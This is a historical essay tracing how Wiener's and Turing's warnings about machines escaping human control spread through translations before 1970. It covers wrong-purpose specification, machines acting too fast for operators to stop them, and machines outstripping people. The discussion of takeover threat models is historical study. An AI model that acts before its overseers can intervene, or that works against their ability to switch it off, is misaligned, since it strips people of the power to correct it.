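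Hermann published *Cybernetics* in English in 1948. The New York firm John Wiley brought out an American edition the same year, printed photographically from the French sheets. History of Information's *Norbert Wiener Issues "Cybernetics"* says that Wiley probably had Hermann supervise the typesetting because the Paris firm specialised in mathematics, but Wiener's account, written in November 1947, suggests that Freymann took the initiative. The arrangement left the first edition full of misprints, which the American printings repeated until 1961. Even so, the book sold well enough that Wiley needed at least five printings in 1948 alone.

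A full French translation of *Cybernetics* seems to have appeared only in 2014, while the popular book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, came out in French in 1952 as *Cybernétique et société*. The most likely reason for the gap is that the Paris edition of *Cybernetics* had already reached the French scientists who could follow the mathematics, most of whom could also read English, and the popular book served everyone else. This is a guess, but it is consistent with Dubarle's review of *Cybernetics* in a French newspaper before the end of 1948.

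2014 is therefore not the earliest date at which a French writer could have read these warnings. The warnings about the factory and the devalued brain were on sale in Paris from 1948, in three pages of plain English with no mathematics. Those who read only French could read about the governing machine in *Le Monde* that December. The popular book followed in French translation in 1952. French readers who had to wait for it missed the technical book's formulas, but they had the better book on machine takeover, because it offered a wider set of warnings than the technical one did at the time.

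### Translations before 1970

The confirmed entries below for *The Human Use* come from Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener*, an online archive page that lists editions by title and translator. This is weaker evidence than a national library catalogue, and the page doesn't name the foreign publishers or mention cuts to the text. A question mark means the date is unconfirmed. The fourth column follows from the dates, since a book published in 1952 can't be a translation of a 1954 text.

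| Language | Year | Title and translator | English edition it could follow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1952 | *Cybernétique et société* | 1950 only | Monoskop |
| German | 1952? | | 1950 only | unconfirmed |
| Swedish | 1952? | | 1950 only | unconfirmed |
| Italian | 1953? | | 1950 only | unconfirmed |
| Japanese | 1954? | | 1950, less probably 1954 | unconfirmed |
| Russian | 1958 | *Kibernetika i obshchestvo*, tr. E. G. Panfilov | either | Monoskop |
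| Spanish | 1958 | *Cybernética y sociedad*, tr. José Novo Cerro | either | Monoskop |
| Polish | 1960? | | either | unconfirmed |
| Serbo-Croatian | 1964 | *Kibernetika i društvo*, tr. Ljubomir Radanović | either | Monoskop |
| Italian | 1966 | *Introduzione alla cibernetica*, tr. Dario Persiani | either | Monoskop |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 1968? | *Cibernética e sociedade*, tr. José Paulo Paes | probably 1954 | Monoskop, with an unclear date |

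The Brazilian entry reads "2nd ed., 1954/1968". The first date probably refers to the English edition Paes translated and the second to the Brazilian book. The 1966 Italian volume may be a reprint of the one supposedly published in 1953, in which case it would be based on the first edition despite its date.

The technical book has fewer confirmed translations. The two with named translators are in a separate Monoskop entry.

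| Language | Year | Translator | English edition it could follow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1953? | | 1948 only | unconfirmed |
| Japanese | 1957? | | 1948 only | unconfirmed |
| Russian | 1958 | G. N. Povarov | 1948 only | Monoskop |
| Spanish | 1960? | | 1948 only | unconfirmed |
| German | 1963? | | 1948 or 1961 | unconfirmed |
| Italian | 1968? | Giampaolo Barosso | either | Monoskop, dated "1968/1982" |

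A Polish translation apparently followed only after 1970.

Russian readers thus got both books in 1958, but *Cybernetics* came without the learning machine, the war game or the question of whether people can turn a machine off. *The Human Use of Human Beings* could have given them the fairy tales and the governing machine, provided the editor left those pages alone. The comparisons of the Communist Party with the Catholic Church at the end of the book were the obvious candidates for cutting. The governing-machine pages were also at risk, because Wiener says there that the Russians were applying game theory to the Cold War and had perhaps improved on it by accounting for the other side's fatigue. A cautious editor who cut that remark might have cut some of the warning with it.

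A Russian scientist with the right connections did not have to wait for either translation. According to *Betrothal and Betrayal* (Peters, 2008), Anatolii Kitov, a young specialist in military computing, obtained the English *Cybernetics* in 1952, when most Soviet critics who wrote about it knew only its title. He could therefore have read it six years before the Russian edition came out. A novelist in Leningrad without access to a military library may have had to wait until about 1958, unless somebody like Kitov had passed the ideas on.

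### What a translator could lose

How much of Wiener's warning survived in translation depends partly on the words "so far" and "yet". In his judgement on the governing machine, they indicate that people have escaped the danger only for the time being, not that it doesn't exist. A translation without them would still read smoothly and seem faithful, but it would reassure the reader. They are the first words to check when comparing the French text of 1952 or the Russian of 1958 with the English.

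"Know-what" is another test of whether a local author had read the translation. Wiener coined the term to match "know-how", and few languages have a ready-made pair, so each translator had to find an equivalent. If a translator chose an unusual one and a local author later used it in an essay on computers, that would be good evidence that the author had read the translation. A flat rendering such as "knowledge of ends" would not provide that evidence, and it would lose much of the original's force.

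### What the two books leave out

Neither book contains the self-improvement argument. Wiener comes closest in the 1961 chapters, where he imagines a chess machine that revises its scores by studying its past games and goes on playing "as a new and better machine". The machine becomes better only at chess, not at revising its scores, and it does not design anything.

The same chapter deals with machines that reproduce themselves. Wiener's method is to feed the same random electrical noise into an unknown device and an adjustable one, compare their outputs, and let the adjustable device tune itself until it behaves like the other. The resulting copy works like the original but has no advantage over it, and there is no reason a copy of the copy should be made any faster. In the new preface, Wiener also reports an urgent need for devices to help with programming, because programming a rigid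 machine by hand is so difficult. He presents this as a practical problem at MIT and draws no conclusion about the future of intelligence.

Wiener also does not predict in either book that machines will surpass people in every kind of thinking, although he describes machines that beat people at checkers, calculate faster and do routine work for less money. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he puts the machine's capacity for independent, purposeful behaviour at less than a thousandth of a human being's. A reader of every edition of both books could have learned that people may lose control by handing decisions to machines or by asking them for the wrong thing, but not that machines would design better machines at an increasing pace.

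## Wiener's 1960 article and God & Golem, Inc.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener used one fairy tale to warn about machines that cannot learn and another to warn about machines that can. He discussed both dangers together in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* published an adapted version on 6 May 1960.

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) begins with a belief he attributes to the man in the street, that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. People who believed this often concluded that they could always intervene to change what a machine was doing, and they dismissed Butler's prediction of machine rule. Wiener replies that Butler's machines had only power, while the new ones also do some thinking and communicating. He cites Arthur Samuel's checkers program as evidence. People who had played against such programs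 found them original, both in their tactics and in how they weighted different features of a position.

### Too fast to correct

Wiener allows that people may in principle come to understand everything that a machine of their own making does. They may not manage it until long after the machine has finished, however. He gives no formula, but his condition for a successful intervention amounts to this:

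time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the damage is done

A fast machine makes the right-hand side smaller, and a machine that learns makes the second term larger, because its designer and operator can no longer follow many of the steps it takes to reach its conclusions. Neither effect requires the machine to be more intelligent than people.

Wiener compares an operator who does not know when to switch a machine off to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot feel whether he is about to fall. He also imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The machinery is neither clever nor hostile, but the owner goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped production.

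Wiener concludes that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In this developed form of the wrong-purpose warning, the machine learns and so finds methods its makers did not foresee. Because it also acts before they can stop it, they have to get the purpose right in advance. Wiener illustrates the warning with the monkey's paw, which had earlier stood for machines that do not learn.

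The article also warns that machines could outstrip people. Wiener writes that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He supposes that many clever Greek slaves in Rome must have controlled less intelligent masters. As machines operate at higher levels, he argues, the catastrophe that Butler foresaw comes nearer.

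Wiener ranked these levels by what a player takes into account. A simple machine scores moves by a fixed rule. A machine one level up revises the rule by studying past games, and a good human player also judges how far back the record is still worth studying. Wiener saw no foreseeable limit to the level engineers could build. He expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time, but thought this level might keep rising. This is closer to the self-improvement argument than anything in the two earlier books, but in Wiener's account people build each new level, and he does not suggest that the steps would speed up.

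### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In a passage reproduced on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine is not a genie, has no will and does not work by magic. He says that, except for occasional malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel argues that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion.

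This objection works well against two of Wiener's comparisons. A slave may dominate his master because he has wishes of his own, and Wiener gives no reason why a checkers program should have any. Wiener also lists the tale of the genie in the *Arabian Nights* among those about literal-minded magic, but that genie is dangerous because it has decided to kill whoever lets it out, not because it takes anything literally.

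The monkey's paw has no will either, but it still does terrible harm. Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions even describes how a machine could do the same. Just as a checkers program told to win may derive the intention of giving up a piece, a war machine told to win on points may derive the intention of giving up a city. Both would be following the programmer's rules perfectly. The passage also does not address speed, or the problem of an operator who finds out too late.

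Wiener and Samuel are partly addressing different questions about originality. Samuel is right that the program did only what its instructions led to. But Wiener claimed that the person who wrote the instructions could not predict the result, and Samuel's losses to the program at checkers are good evidence for that.

Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments for an editor, Samuel (1981) cites the 1960 article as an example of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and judges the fears largely unjustified. Yet in the same comments he endorses a sentence from a paper Wiener had published in the early 1950s, that the danger of machines lies in their embodying "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not in a will of their own. A badly chosen purpose would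 seem to be one such shortcoming, so the two may have disagreed mainly about how much damage such a mistake could do before somebody corrected it.

### God & Golem, Inc.

Wiener returned to the argument in *God & Golem, Inc.*, a short book based partly on lectures at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar that summer at Royaumont, near Paris. It came out in 1964, just after he died in Stockholm. Crichton, in *Norbert Wiener On Man and His Machine*, a review for the Harvard student newspaper, called it his first posthumous publication. The golem of the title is the clay figure that Rabbi Löw of Prague brought to life in Jewish legend.

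Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, asks whether a creator can play a serious game against his own creature, as God plays against the Devil in the Book of Job. Samuel's program showed him that a human creator can, and can lose. He illustrates this with the same kind of weighted score that Samuel's program used:

merit = a × command of the board + b × mobility + c × number of pieces

He gives 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as possible ratios for the weights a, b and c. Suppose one move scores 3, 1 and 2 on the three features and another scores 2, 3 and 3 (these scores are invented). With the weights 9, 4 and 4, the totals are 39 and 42, so the machine plays the second move. With 10, 3 and 2, the totals are 37 and 35, so it plays the first. The programmer writes the method for revising the weights, but the record of past games determines their values.

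This is also Wiener's answer to the objection that the designer has built in all the machine's intelligence. He accepts the objection in one sense, but points out that a designer who had foreseen all the machine's new habits should have no trouble beating it. To avoid exaggerating the result, he adds that Samuel was by his own account no checkers expert, and could beat the program again after some more instruction and practice.

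The method works only where there is a clear test of success. Wiener contrasts checkers with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules and nobody can learn how to win. War and business lie between the two. People can turn them into games with definite rules, but the rules may leave out most of what matters.

### Machines that copy themselves

The chapters on reproduction give a plain-language version of the copying method from the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*. Wiener adds a comparison with Darwin. Copying is never perfectly accurate, so copies vary, and each copy can serve as the model for the next, so variations can be passed on. Machines could therefore in principle evolve by natural selection.

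Philosophers and biochemists told Wiener that the analogy with life was superficial, since living matter copies itself through the chemistry of its molecules. He agreed that the details differ, but thought it presumptuous to deny that one process could help explain the other. More important for the history of takeover warnings, the variations he describes are copying errors, so a machine would produce a better successor by accident rather than by design. Wiener does not claim that the process would speed up or make machines more intelligent.

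### Gadget worshippers and the monkey's paw

*God & Golem, Inc.* warns about people's motives for delegating decisions to machines. Wiener describes the "gadget worshiper", who admires machines because they are fast, obedient and never answer back. Such a person may also want to avoid responsibility for a terrible decision. Wiener compares this to the blank cartridges issued to some members of a firing squad, and to castaways drawing lots to decide whom to eat. He expects the official who starts a nuclear war to ease his conscience in the same way. In this discussion he mentions Čapek's *R.U.R.* as a picture of the ideal subordinate, so a foreign author who mentions the play alongside Wiener's ideas may have found both in this book.

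Wiener then retells the fairy tales at greater length. He writes that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expects the same of automation. He adds to his war-game example that the programmer would have to explicitly include survival in the definition of victory. No one has the expertise to write that definition, because no one has fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. Wiener suspected that the United States and Russia were nevertheless considering learning machines to choose the moment of attack.

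In the book, Wiener explains more clearly why automation makes an old problem worse. People usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back when something goes wrong. If a machine does the checking and nobody can inspect it until the end, its makers must foresee every step. He would not want to ride in a self-steering car on its first trial unless it had a handle for taking control. Fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, protect only against dangers that somebody has recognised.

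Wiener's remedy is to keep people involved from the start. A translating machine might offer several versions of each sentence and let an expert choose. A medical machine might pick out signs for the doctor but should not complete the diagnosis, because any fixed policy would sooner or later cause illness and death.

Wiener's changes between the two texts could help identify which one a foreign author used. The bottle factory appears only in the article. The Greek slave appears in both, but Wiener uses him in the article to show that an intelligent servant may end up in charge, and in the book to represent the false hope that machines will do people's thinking for them.

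### The book in translation

The German edition, *Gott & Golem, Inc.*, came out in Düsseldorf in 1965. Its library record lists Eva Maria Ritter among the contributors, and in the English preface Wiener thanks his secretary, Mrs. Eva-Maria Ritter. If she was the translator, she is less likely to have seriously misunderstood the argument, because she had helped Wiener prepare the original.

Monoskop's page on *God and Golem, Inc.* lists three more translations with named translators: a 1966 Russian translation by M. N. Aronz and R. A. Fesenko, a 1967 Spanish one by Javier Alejo, and a 1969 Romanian one by Edmond Nicolau and Lucia Nasta. The Russian title, *Tvorets i robot* ("Creator and Robot"), names neither God nor the golem. Someone should also compare the Russian text with the English, especially the passage on learning machines and the atomic button, because a Soviet editor who objected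 to Wiener's remarks there about Russia might have removed his main example of a badly chosen purpose.

There is little evidence for a Japanese edition. Reading Length, an online book database, lists one published by Misuzu Shobō in 1965, with a title meaning "Science and God". A 1967 Italian edition is unconfirmed, and the book seems to have had no French edition until about 2000.

### The article, Moscow and Royaumont

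No translation of the 1960 article has been found. The *Bibliography of Norbert Wiener* (1966) lists only the English text, but it also omits the French and Russian translations of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, so it is weak evidence that no translation exists. The appendices to the second Russian edition of *Cybernetics* (1968) are an obvious place to look. If the article is there, it reached Russian readers in translation two years after *God & Golem, Inc.* did.

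Wiener visited Moscow in the summer of 1960, soon after the article came out. The Soviet philosophy journal *Voprosy filosofii* may have printed a conversation with him in its ninth issue that year, but this is unconfirmed, as is whether he repeated the warning in it. The journal did print his essay "Science and Society" in its seventh issue of 1961. In *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener describes the essay as a protest against applying science rigidly, in Russia or anywhere else, and says that a considerably longer article alongside it set out his errors from a strictly Marxist standpoint. His description does not mention machines, so unless the Russian text contains more than he reports, the essay did not warn Soviet readers of a machine takeover.

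French readers had a better chance of encountering the warning. Wiener's Royaumont talk, "L'homme et la machine", appeared in the conference proceedings in Paris in 1965, according to the *Bibliography of Norbert Wiener*. He used material from the talk in *God & Golem, Inc.*, so it probably contains at least part of the warning, but determining how much would require checking the proceedings.

*Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener in the American press, covered the danger of "thinking machines", but it was in English and has no confirmed translation.

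### Earliest dates for the developed warning

The dates below are for printed texts that contain, or may contain, the wrong-purpose warning in its developed form.

| Language | Earliest confirmed text | Possible alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| English | article in *Science*, 6 May 1960 | none found |
| German | *Gott & Golem, Inc.*, 1965 | *Cybernetics*, 1963?, if it follows the 1961 edition |
| Russian | *Tvorets i robot*, 1966 | conversation in *Voprosy filosofii*, 1960? |
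| Spanish | *Dios y Golem*, 1967 | none found |
| Romanian | *Dumnezeu şi Golem*, 1969 | none found |
| French | none | "L'homme et la machine", 1965, if it includes the warning |
| Japanese | none | translation of *God & Golem, Inc.*, 1965? |
| Italian | none | translation of *God & Golem, Inc.*, 1967?; *Cybernetics*, 1968? |
| Polish | none | none found |
| Swedish | none | none found |

A Soviet scientist who read English and had access to *Science*, or to one of the Soviet copies of foreign journals, could have read the article in 1960. A writer in any country who finished a text before 6 May 1960 could have got Wiener's developed warning only by hearing the Chicago lecture, talking to him or someone who knew his views, or seeing a manuscript. If the text was finished before 27 December 1959, the lecture could not have been the source.

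## Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence

Ten years before Wiener's article in *Science*, Alan Turing published a paper in the philosophy journal *Mind* that was far more cheerful about what computers might do. He had designed a computer for Britain's National Physical Laboratory and was by then writing programs for the one at the University of Manchester. He wanted to convince philosophers that a computer could one day think.

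### The game, the machine and the child

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) finds the question "Can machines think?" too vague and replaces it with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicts that in about fifty years, a computer with a store of about 10⁹ binary digits will play well enough that an average interrogator will have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions.

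Turing's emphasis on conversation came from his critics. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), he was content with chess as a first test until the second half of 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi insisted on mastery of human language.

Turing next explains why one kind of machine is enough. A digital computer moves in steps from one definite state to another, and two rules describe such a machine completely:

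next state = f(present state, input)

output = g(present state)

Anyone with the tables for f and g can work out what the machine will do, and so can another computer with enough storage and speed. A single computer can therefore imitate every machine of this type, given the right program. Turing called such a computer universal. The question about thinking then becomes one about storage, speed and programming, and he expected programming to be the hard part.

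Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he estimated, sixty people might program a machine to play the imitation game well in fifty years if they threw nothing away (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits). He preferred to program something like a child's mind and then teach it. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat its last action, and a punishment signal less likely. The teacher would also need to give it orders in some language, because rewards and punishments alone carry very little information. If one child machine learned badly, the experimenter would change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to correct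 it.

### Heads in the sand

Turing answers nine objections between his discussions of the universal machine and the child machine. The second, which he calls "Heads in the Sand", is that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so one should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He doesn't say what the consequences would be.

Turing writes that most people who consider the matter like to believe that Man is superior to the rest of creation, though they seldom say so openly. They would most like proof that he is necessarily superior, since there would then be "no danger of him losing his commanding position". Turing expects this feeling to be strong in intellectuals, who value the power of thinking more than other people do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it.

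In a two-sentence reply, Turing says he does not think the argument is substantial enough to need refuting. He thinks consolation would be more appropriate, and suggests that people might look for it in the transmigration of souls.

Turing's reply is logically fair, because "it cannot happen" does not follow from "it would be dreadful", however dreadful the outcome. But he rejects only that inference. He never argues that the consequences would be harmless or that people would keep their position. A reader could even construct a warning from his argument. If people are out of danger only when they are necessarily superior, and Turing argues in the rest of the paper that they have no such superiority in thinking, then the danger remains.

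This is just enough to make the passage a takeover warning of the outstripping kind, though the warning is only implied, in a single clause. Turing attributes the worry to other people and makes a joke of it. He doesn't say when or how humans would lose command.

Turing had been more explicit in his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) traces the objection to that report, where Turing wrote that everyone who admits the possibility of intellectual rivals agrees that it would be very disagreeable. He compared it to the possibility that another animal species might supersede humanity, but left the comparison out of the 1950 paper. The report was not published until 1968, so until then a foreign reader could have known about it only through someone who had seen it.

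### Passages that resemble later warnings

Several other passages look like warnings to anyone who knows what Wiener and Good wrote afterwards.

The first relevant passage is Turing's reply to an objection from mathematical logic. For any given machine of a certain type, there are questions that it will answer wrongly or not at all, and some people took this as proof of human superiority. Turing replies that a person who finds such a question has beaten only that one machine. There might be people cleverer than any given machine, but also "other machines cleverer again, and so on". He is answering an argument about logic, and does not say that anybody will build these cleverer machines or that they would give orders.

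Turing comes closer to the self-improvement argument when he discusses whether a machine can be the subject of its own thought. He writes that a machine may help to make up its own programs, or predict the effect of changes in its own structure. By observing the results of its behaviour, it can modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. He calls these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". Gonçalves applies that phrase to a long list of abilities Turing discusses, including kindness, humour and falling in love, but in the paper it directly follows the remarks on self-modification.

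Seven pages later, Turing explains how an intelligent experimenter could speed up the evolution of child machines. If the experimenter were a machine, this would be most of the self-improvement argument. But Turing's experimenter is human, and his machine adjusts its programs for a purpose it already has. A foreign author could have combined the two passages, but would deserve credit for doing so.

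Turing's analogy with nuclear physics is even easier to misread. A neutron entering a small atomic pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggests that most human minds resemble the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are "super-critical" and may turn one idea into a whole theory. If each idea produces an average of 0.5 others, the total starting from one idea approaches 2. If each produces 1.5, the tenth round alone adds about 58. Turing asks whether a machine could be super-critical too. In this analogy ideas multiply, but the mind that has them does not get better at thinking or build another mind.

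One passage anticipates part of Wiener's 1960 argument. Turing says that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what it will do. Like Wiener later, he rejects the idea that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do, but he does not ask whether an operator could stop it in time. He observes only that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the complete discipline of ordinary computation. A European who wrote in 1955 that nobody would understand how learning machines reached their results could have taken that idea from Turing, but not the idea that it was dangerous.

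On the last page, Turing hopes that machines will eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He had told *The Times* in June 1949 that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete on equal terms in any field of the human intellect. Neither statement predicts that the machines will win. In the paper, he then asks where to begin. Some people favour chess, while others would give a machine good sense organs and teach it English, and he recommends trying both.

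### Readers who found more in the paper

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* divides the "heads in the sand" objection into three fears: that people would lose their best reason for feeling superior, that machines that think much better might supplant them, and that machines might dominate people, enslaving or exterminating them. The first fear is plainly in Turing's paragraph. His phrase "commanding position" suggests the other two, but enslavement and extermination are the encyclopedia's additions. Although the list is a reasonable account of what somebody might fear, it is a poor guide to what a reader in 1960 would have found in the paper.

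Gonçalves offers a more serious challenge to the view that the paper contains almost no warning. He argues that Turing made the same point every year from 1947 to 1951, and that the joking tone was satire of intellectuals who feared losing their power. In an earlier thesis, Gonçalves (2020) writes that the future Turing predicted may look as much like a dystopia as a utopia. On this reading, the 1950 objection condenses what Turing said openly on the radio a year later.

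That interpretation may well be right about Turing's opinions, but it depends on reading the paper alongside the 1948 report and the radio talks. A foreign author who had only the issue of *Mind*, or a translation from it, could not make that comparison. For a history of how these warnings spread, the paper therefore counts as a forecast of what machines will be able to do, with one ironic reference to losing control of them.

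The tone of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* also suits its purpose. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, a fellow logician, said that Turing meant the paper less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda", a remark Jack Copeland quotes in his introduction to a reprint. If Turing wanted people to take thinking machines seriously, he had little reason to dwell on their dangers.

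Some of Turing's British contemporaries raised the danger themselves. After his 1949 comments in *The Times*, the Benedictine monk Dom Illtyd Trethowan warned in a letter to the newspaper, quoted by Gonçalves, that even materialists would have to protect themselves, like Butler's Erewhonians, against "the possible hostility of the machines". In 1952 the Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays published a hostile reply to the 1950 paper, which referred to the "Frankenstein nature" of the machine mind and proposed borrowing Čapek's word "robot". A foreign reader who followed the English debate could therefore have seen Butler, Frankenstein and Čapek linked to Turing, although none of them appears in the text of his paper.

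### Translations and reprints before 1970

The translations provide little evidence that Turing's 1950 paper circulated widely from the start, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* calls it one of the most frequently cited in modern philosophical literature.

| Language | Date | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 1960? | with an added text by the mathematician John von Neumann | unconfirmed |
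| Italian | 1965? | in an anthology edited by Vittorio Somenzi | unconfirmed |
| German | 1967? | in the journal *Kursbuch* | unconfirmed |
| Spanish | 1968? | in the translation of James Newman's anthology *The World of Mathematics* | unconfirmed |
| Polish | 1972 | in the translation of the anthology *Computers and Thought* | confirmed, but too late |
| French | 1980s? | | none found before 1970 |

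The Italian date is plausible but unconfirmed. An online text of the translation, *Macchine calcolatrici ed intelligenza*, comes from *La filosofia degli automi* (Turin, 1986), edited by Somenzi and Roberto Cordeschi. TecaLibri's Italian reading list, *copertine scienze cognitive*, includes the same volume and another Italian version from 1992. The 1986 anthology may be a new edition of one that Somenzi edited alone in 1965, but a copy of the earlier book would need to be checked to confirm that it included Turing's paper.

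Anthologies could be slow to bring the paper to readers abroad, as in Poland. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman's American collection *Computers and Thought* came out in 1963, and a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Can Machines Think?*, cites it as one of the many places that reprinted the paper. D. Gajkowicz's Polish translation, *Maszyny liczące a inteligencja*, appeared in the Warsaw edition of the collection in 1972, nine years after the American book and twenty-two years after the paper's publication in *Mind*.

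If all four unconfirmed dates are right, the paper was translated into only four languages in its first twenty years, the first after ten years and the other three after at least fifteen. The Russian version may have been a book devoted mainly to Turing, but the Italian, German and Spanish versions would have appeared alongside other authors' work in a collection or a journal. Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, also published in 1950, was translated into French within two years and into Russian and Spanish within eight.

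The translations are also harder to trace because of how they were published. The *Index translationum* would have no entry for the *Kursbuch* version, and it normally lists an anthology under its editor or title, so a search for Turing's name could miss every translation except the Russian one. A translation may therefore exist in French or another language with no known version.

Any university library that took *Mind* had the paper in English from late 1950, and Newman's popular anthology brought it to general bookshops in 1956. It is therefore reasonable to say that the paper circulated widely among readers of English, but it did so among other readers only after 1970.

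### What a citation of the paper proves

A foreign author who cites Turing's 1950 paper in *Mind* had access to its discussion of the imitation game, the universal machine and the child machine, and to its replies to objections. Turing made his explicit remarks about machines taking control in his 1951 radio talks, so the citation does not show that the author knew of them. If the author also predicts that machines will rule, the citation accounts for the idea of a thinking machine but not for that prediction.

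A Soviet story shows both the value and the limits of such a reference as historical evidence. In 1961 the physicist Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, published "The Game". The Russian philosophy site hardproblem.ru translated it into English in *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (2018). In the story, 1,400 young mathematicians spend a Sunday in a stadium passing each other binary numbers according to fixed rules. The next day their professor reveals that they were acting as the parts of a computer and had translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, though none of them knows Portuguese. He concludes that machines do not think.

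The professor cites "Turing's article" for the claim that the only way to find out whether machines can think is to become a machine. Turing discusses this claim as the extreme form of an objection he rejects. On the same page of *Mind*, he says that people avoid endless argument about other minds through a "polite convention that everyone thinks". In the story, a student says that people have just politely agreed that all of them can think.

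Dneprov very likely knew this page, or a detailed account of it, given the misreading and the unusual phrase that come from it. The Russian original needs checking, since a modern translator may have brought the wording closer to Turing's. Dneprov could have used the English text or, if it did come out in 1960, the Russian translation, and "The Game" does not show which. Nobody in the story mentions machines taking control, so it is not evidence that Turing's takeover warning had reached Moscow by 1961.

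The paper could still have led a reader indirectly to a takeover warning. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) confirms that Turing's bibliography includes chapters 23 to 25 of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, which contain "The Book of the Machines". Turing does not mention Butler in the text, so an editor who dropped the bibliography would have removed the only reference to him. A comparison of the translations would therefore best begin by checking whether each one kept the bibliography.

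Turing's entry also dates *Erewhon* to the 1860s, although it came out in 1872. A foreign author who cites those three chapters with Turing's date probably found the reference in his paper. That author could then have found Butler's full account of machine rule in a library.

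## Turing's two radio talks of 1951

Turing's 1950 paper mentions people losing their "commanding position" in a single ironic clause. He discussed the prospect openly the following year in two talks, which Copeland (2004) prints in full in *The Essential Turing*. The BBC broadcast "Can Digital Computers Think?" on its highbrow Third Programme on 15 May 1951 and repeated it on 3 July. Turing gave "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" around 1951 for *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service discussion programme produced in Manchester.

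People often confuse the two talks. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an Oxford University Press blog article, says that Turing signalled his irony by citing Butler's *Erewhon* when he compared thinking machines to the pig and the rat. Turing made that comparison only in "Can Digital Computers Think?" and cited *Erewhon* only in "A Heretical Theory". The confusion matters because "A Heretical Theory" is the only one of the two in which Turing says that machines will take control, and the only one known to have been in print before 1970.

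### "Can Digital Computers Think?"

As in the 1950 paper, Turing argues from universality that if the brain is a kind of calculating machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He admits that the argument assumes calculation could predict the brain's behaviour, which the physicist Arthur Eddington thought impossible even in theory. It also requires enough storage, probably at least a hundred times what the Manchester computer had. He compares the programmer to someone on a desert island writing a treatise about family life on Mars, who does not have enough paper and would not know what to write anyway.

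He then discusses Ada Lovelace's remark from the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". As in the paper, Turing denies that people must know what their orders will lead to. A gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. He thinks people should be pleased when a machine surprises them, as a teacher is pleased with a pupil.

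The warning comes near the end, where Turing turns from rational objections to what he calls irrational ones. Many people, he says, oppose the idea of a thinking machine simply because they dislike it, and he can see why:

1. A machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do.
2. People might still keep it subservient, for instance by turning off the power "at strategic moments".
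3. Even then they would, as a species, "feel greatly humbled".
4. Pigs or rats could in theory overtake people too. Nobody worries about this, because their intelligence has hardly increased and any such change would take millions of years.
5. If machines overtake people at all, they will almost certainly do so within the next thousand years. This is "remote but not astronomically remote", and can reasonably cause anxiety.

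Turing calls the dislike irrational because it is no evidence that machines cannot think, but he does not call the anxiety groundless. He had answered the "heads in the sand" objection the same way in 1950. He also returns to a comparison with animals from his 1948 report that he had left out of the 1950 paper.

The passage warns that machines could outstrip people, but the warning is weaker than people often suppose. Turing predicts humiliation and leaves open whether people would stay in charge. Turning off the machines' power works only if somebody recognises the strategic moment to do it, and Wiener later argued that people might not. Turing does not pursue the point, and the talk would be complete without the warning. He declines to comfort his listeners with a human trait that no machine could imitate, hopes that nobody will put much effort into giving machines human bodies, and closes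 by saying that trying to build a thinking machine should help people find out how they themselves think.

### "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory"

Here Turing argues against the common claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you". He describes a machine that learns from a schoolmaster who knows nothing about its inner workings, and that spends most of its time on chess, Go and perhaps bridge. It keeps a chronological record of everything it has said, heard and played, and "indexes of experiences". When it has to choose, it uses these indexes to find what it did in similar situations and whether the outcome was good. At first it simply takes the action that the most past cases favour. The schoolmaster has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain.

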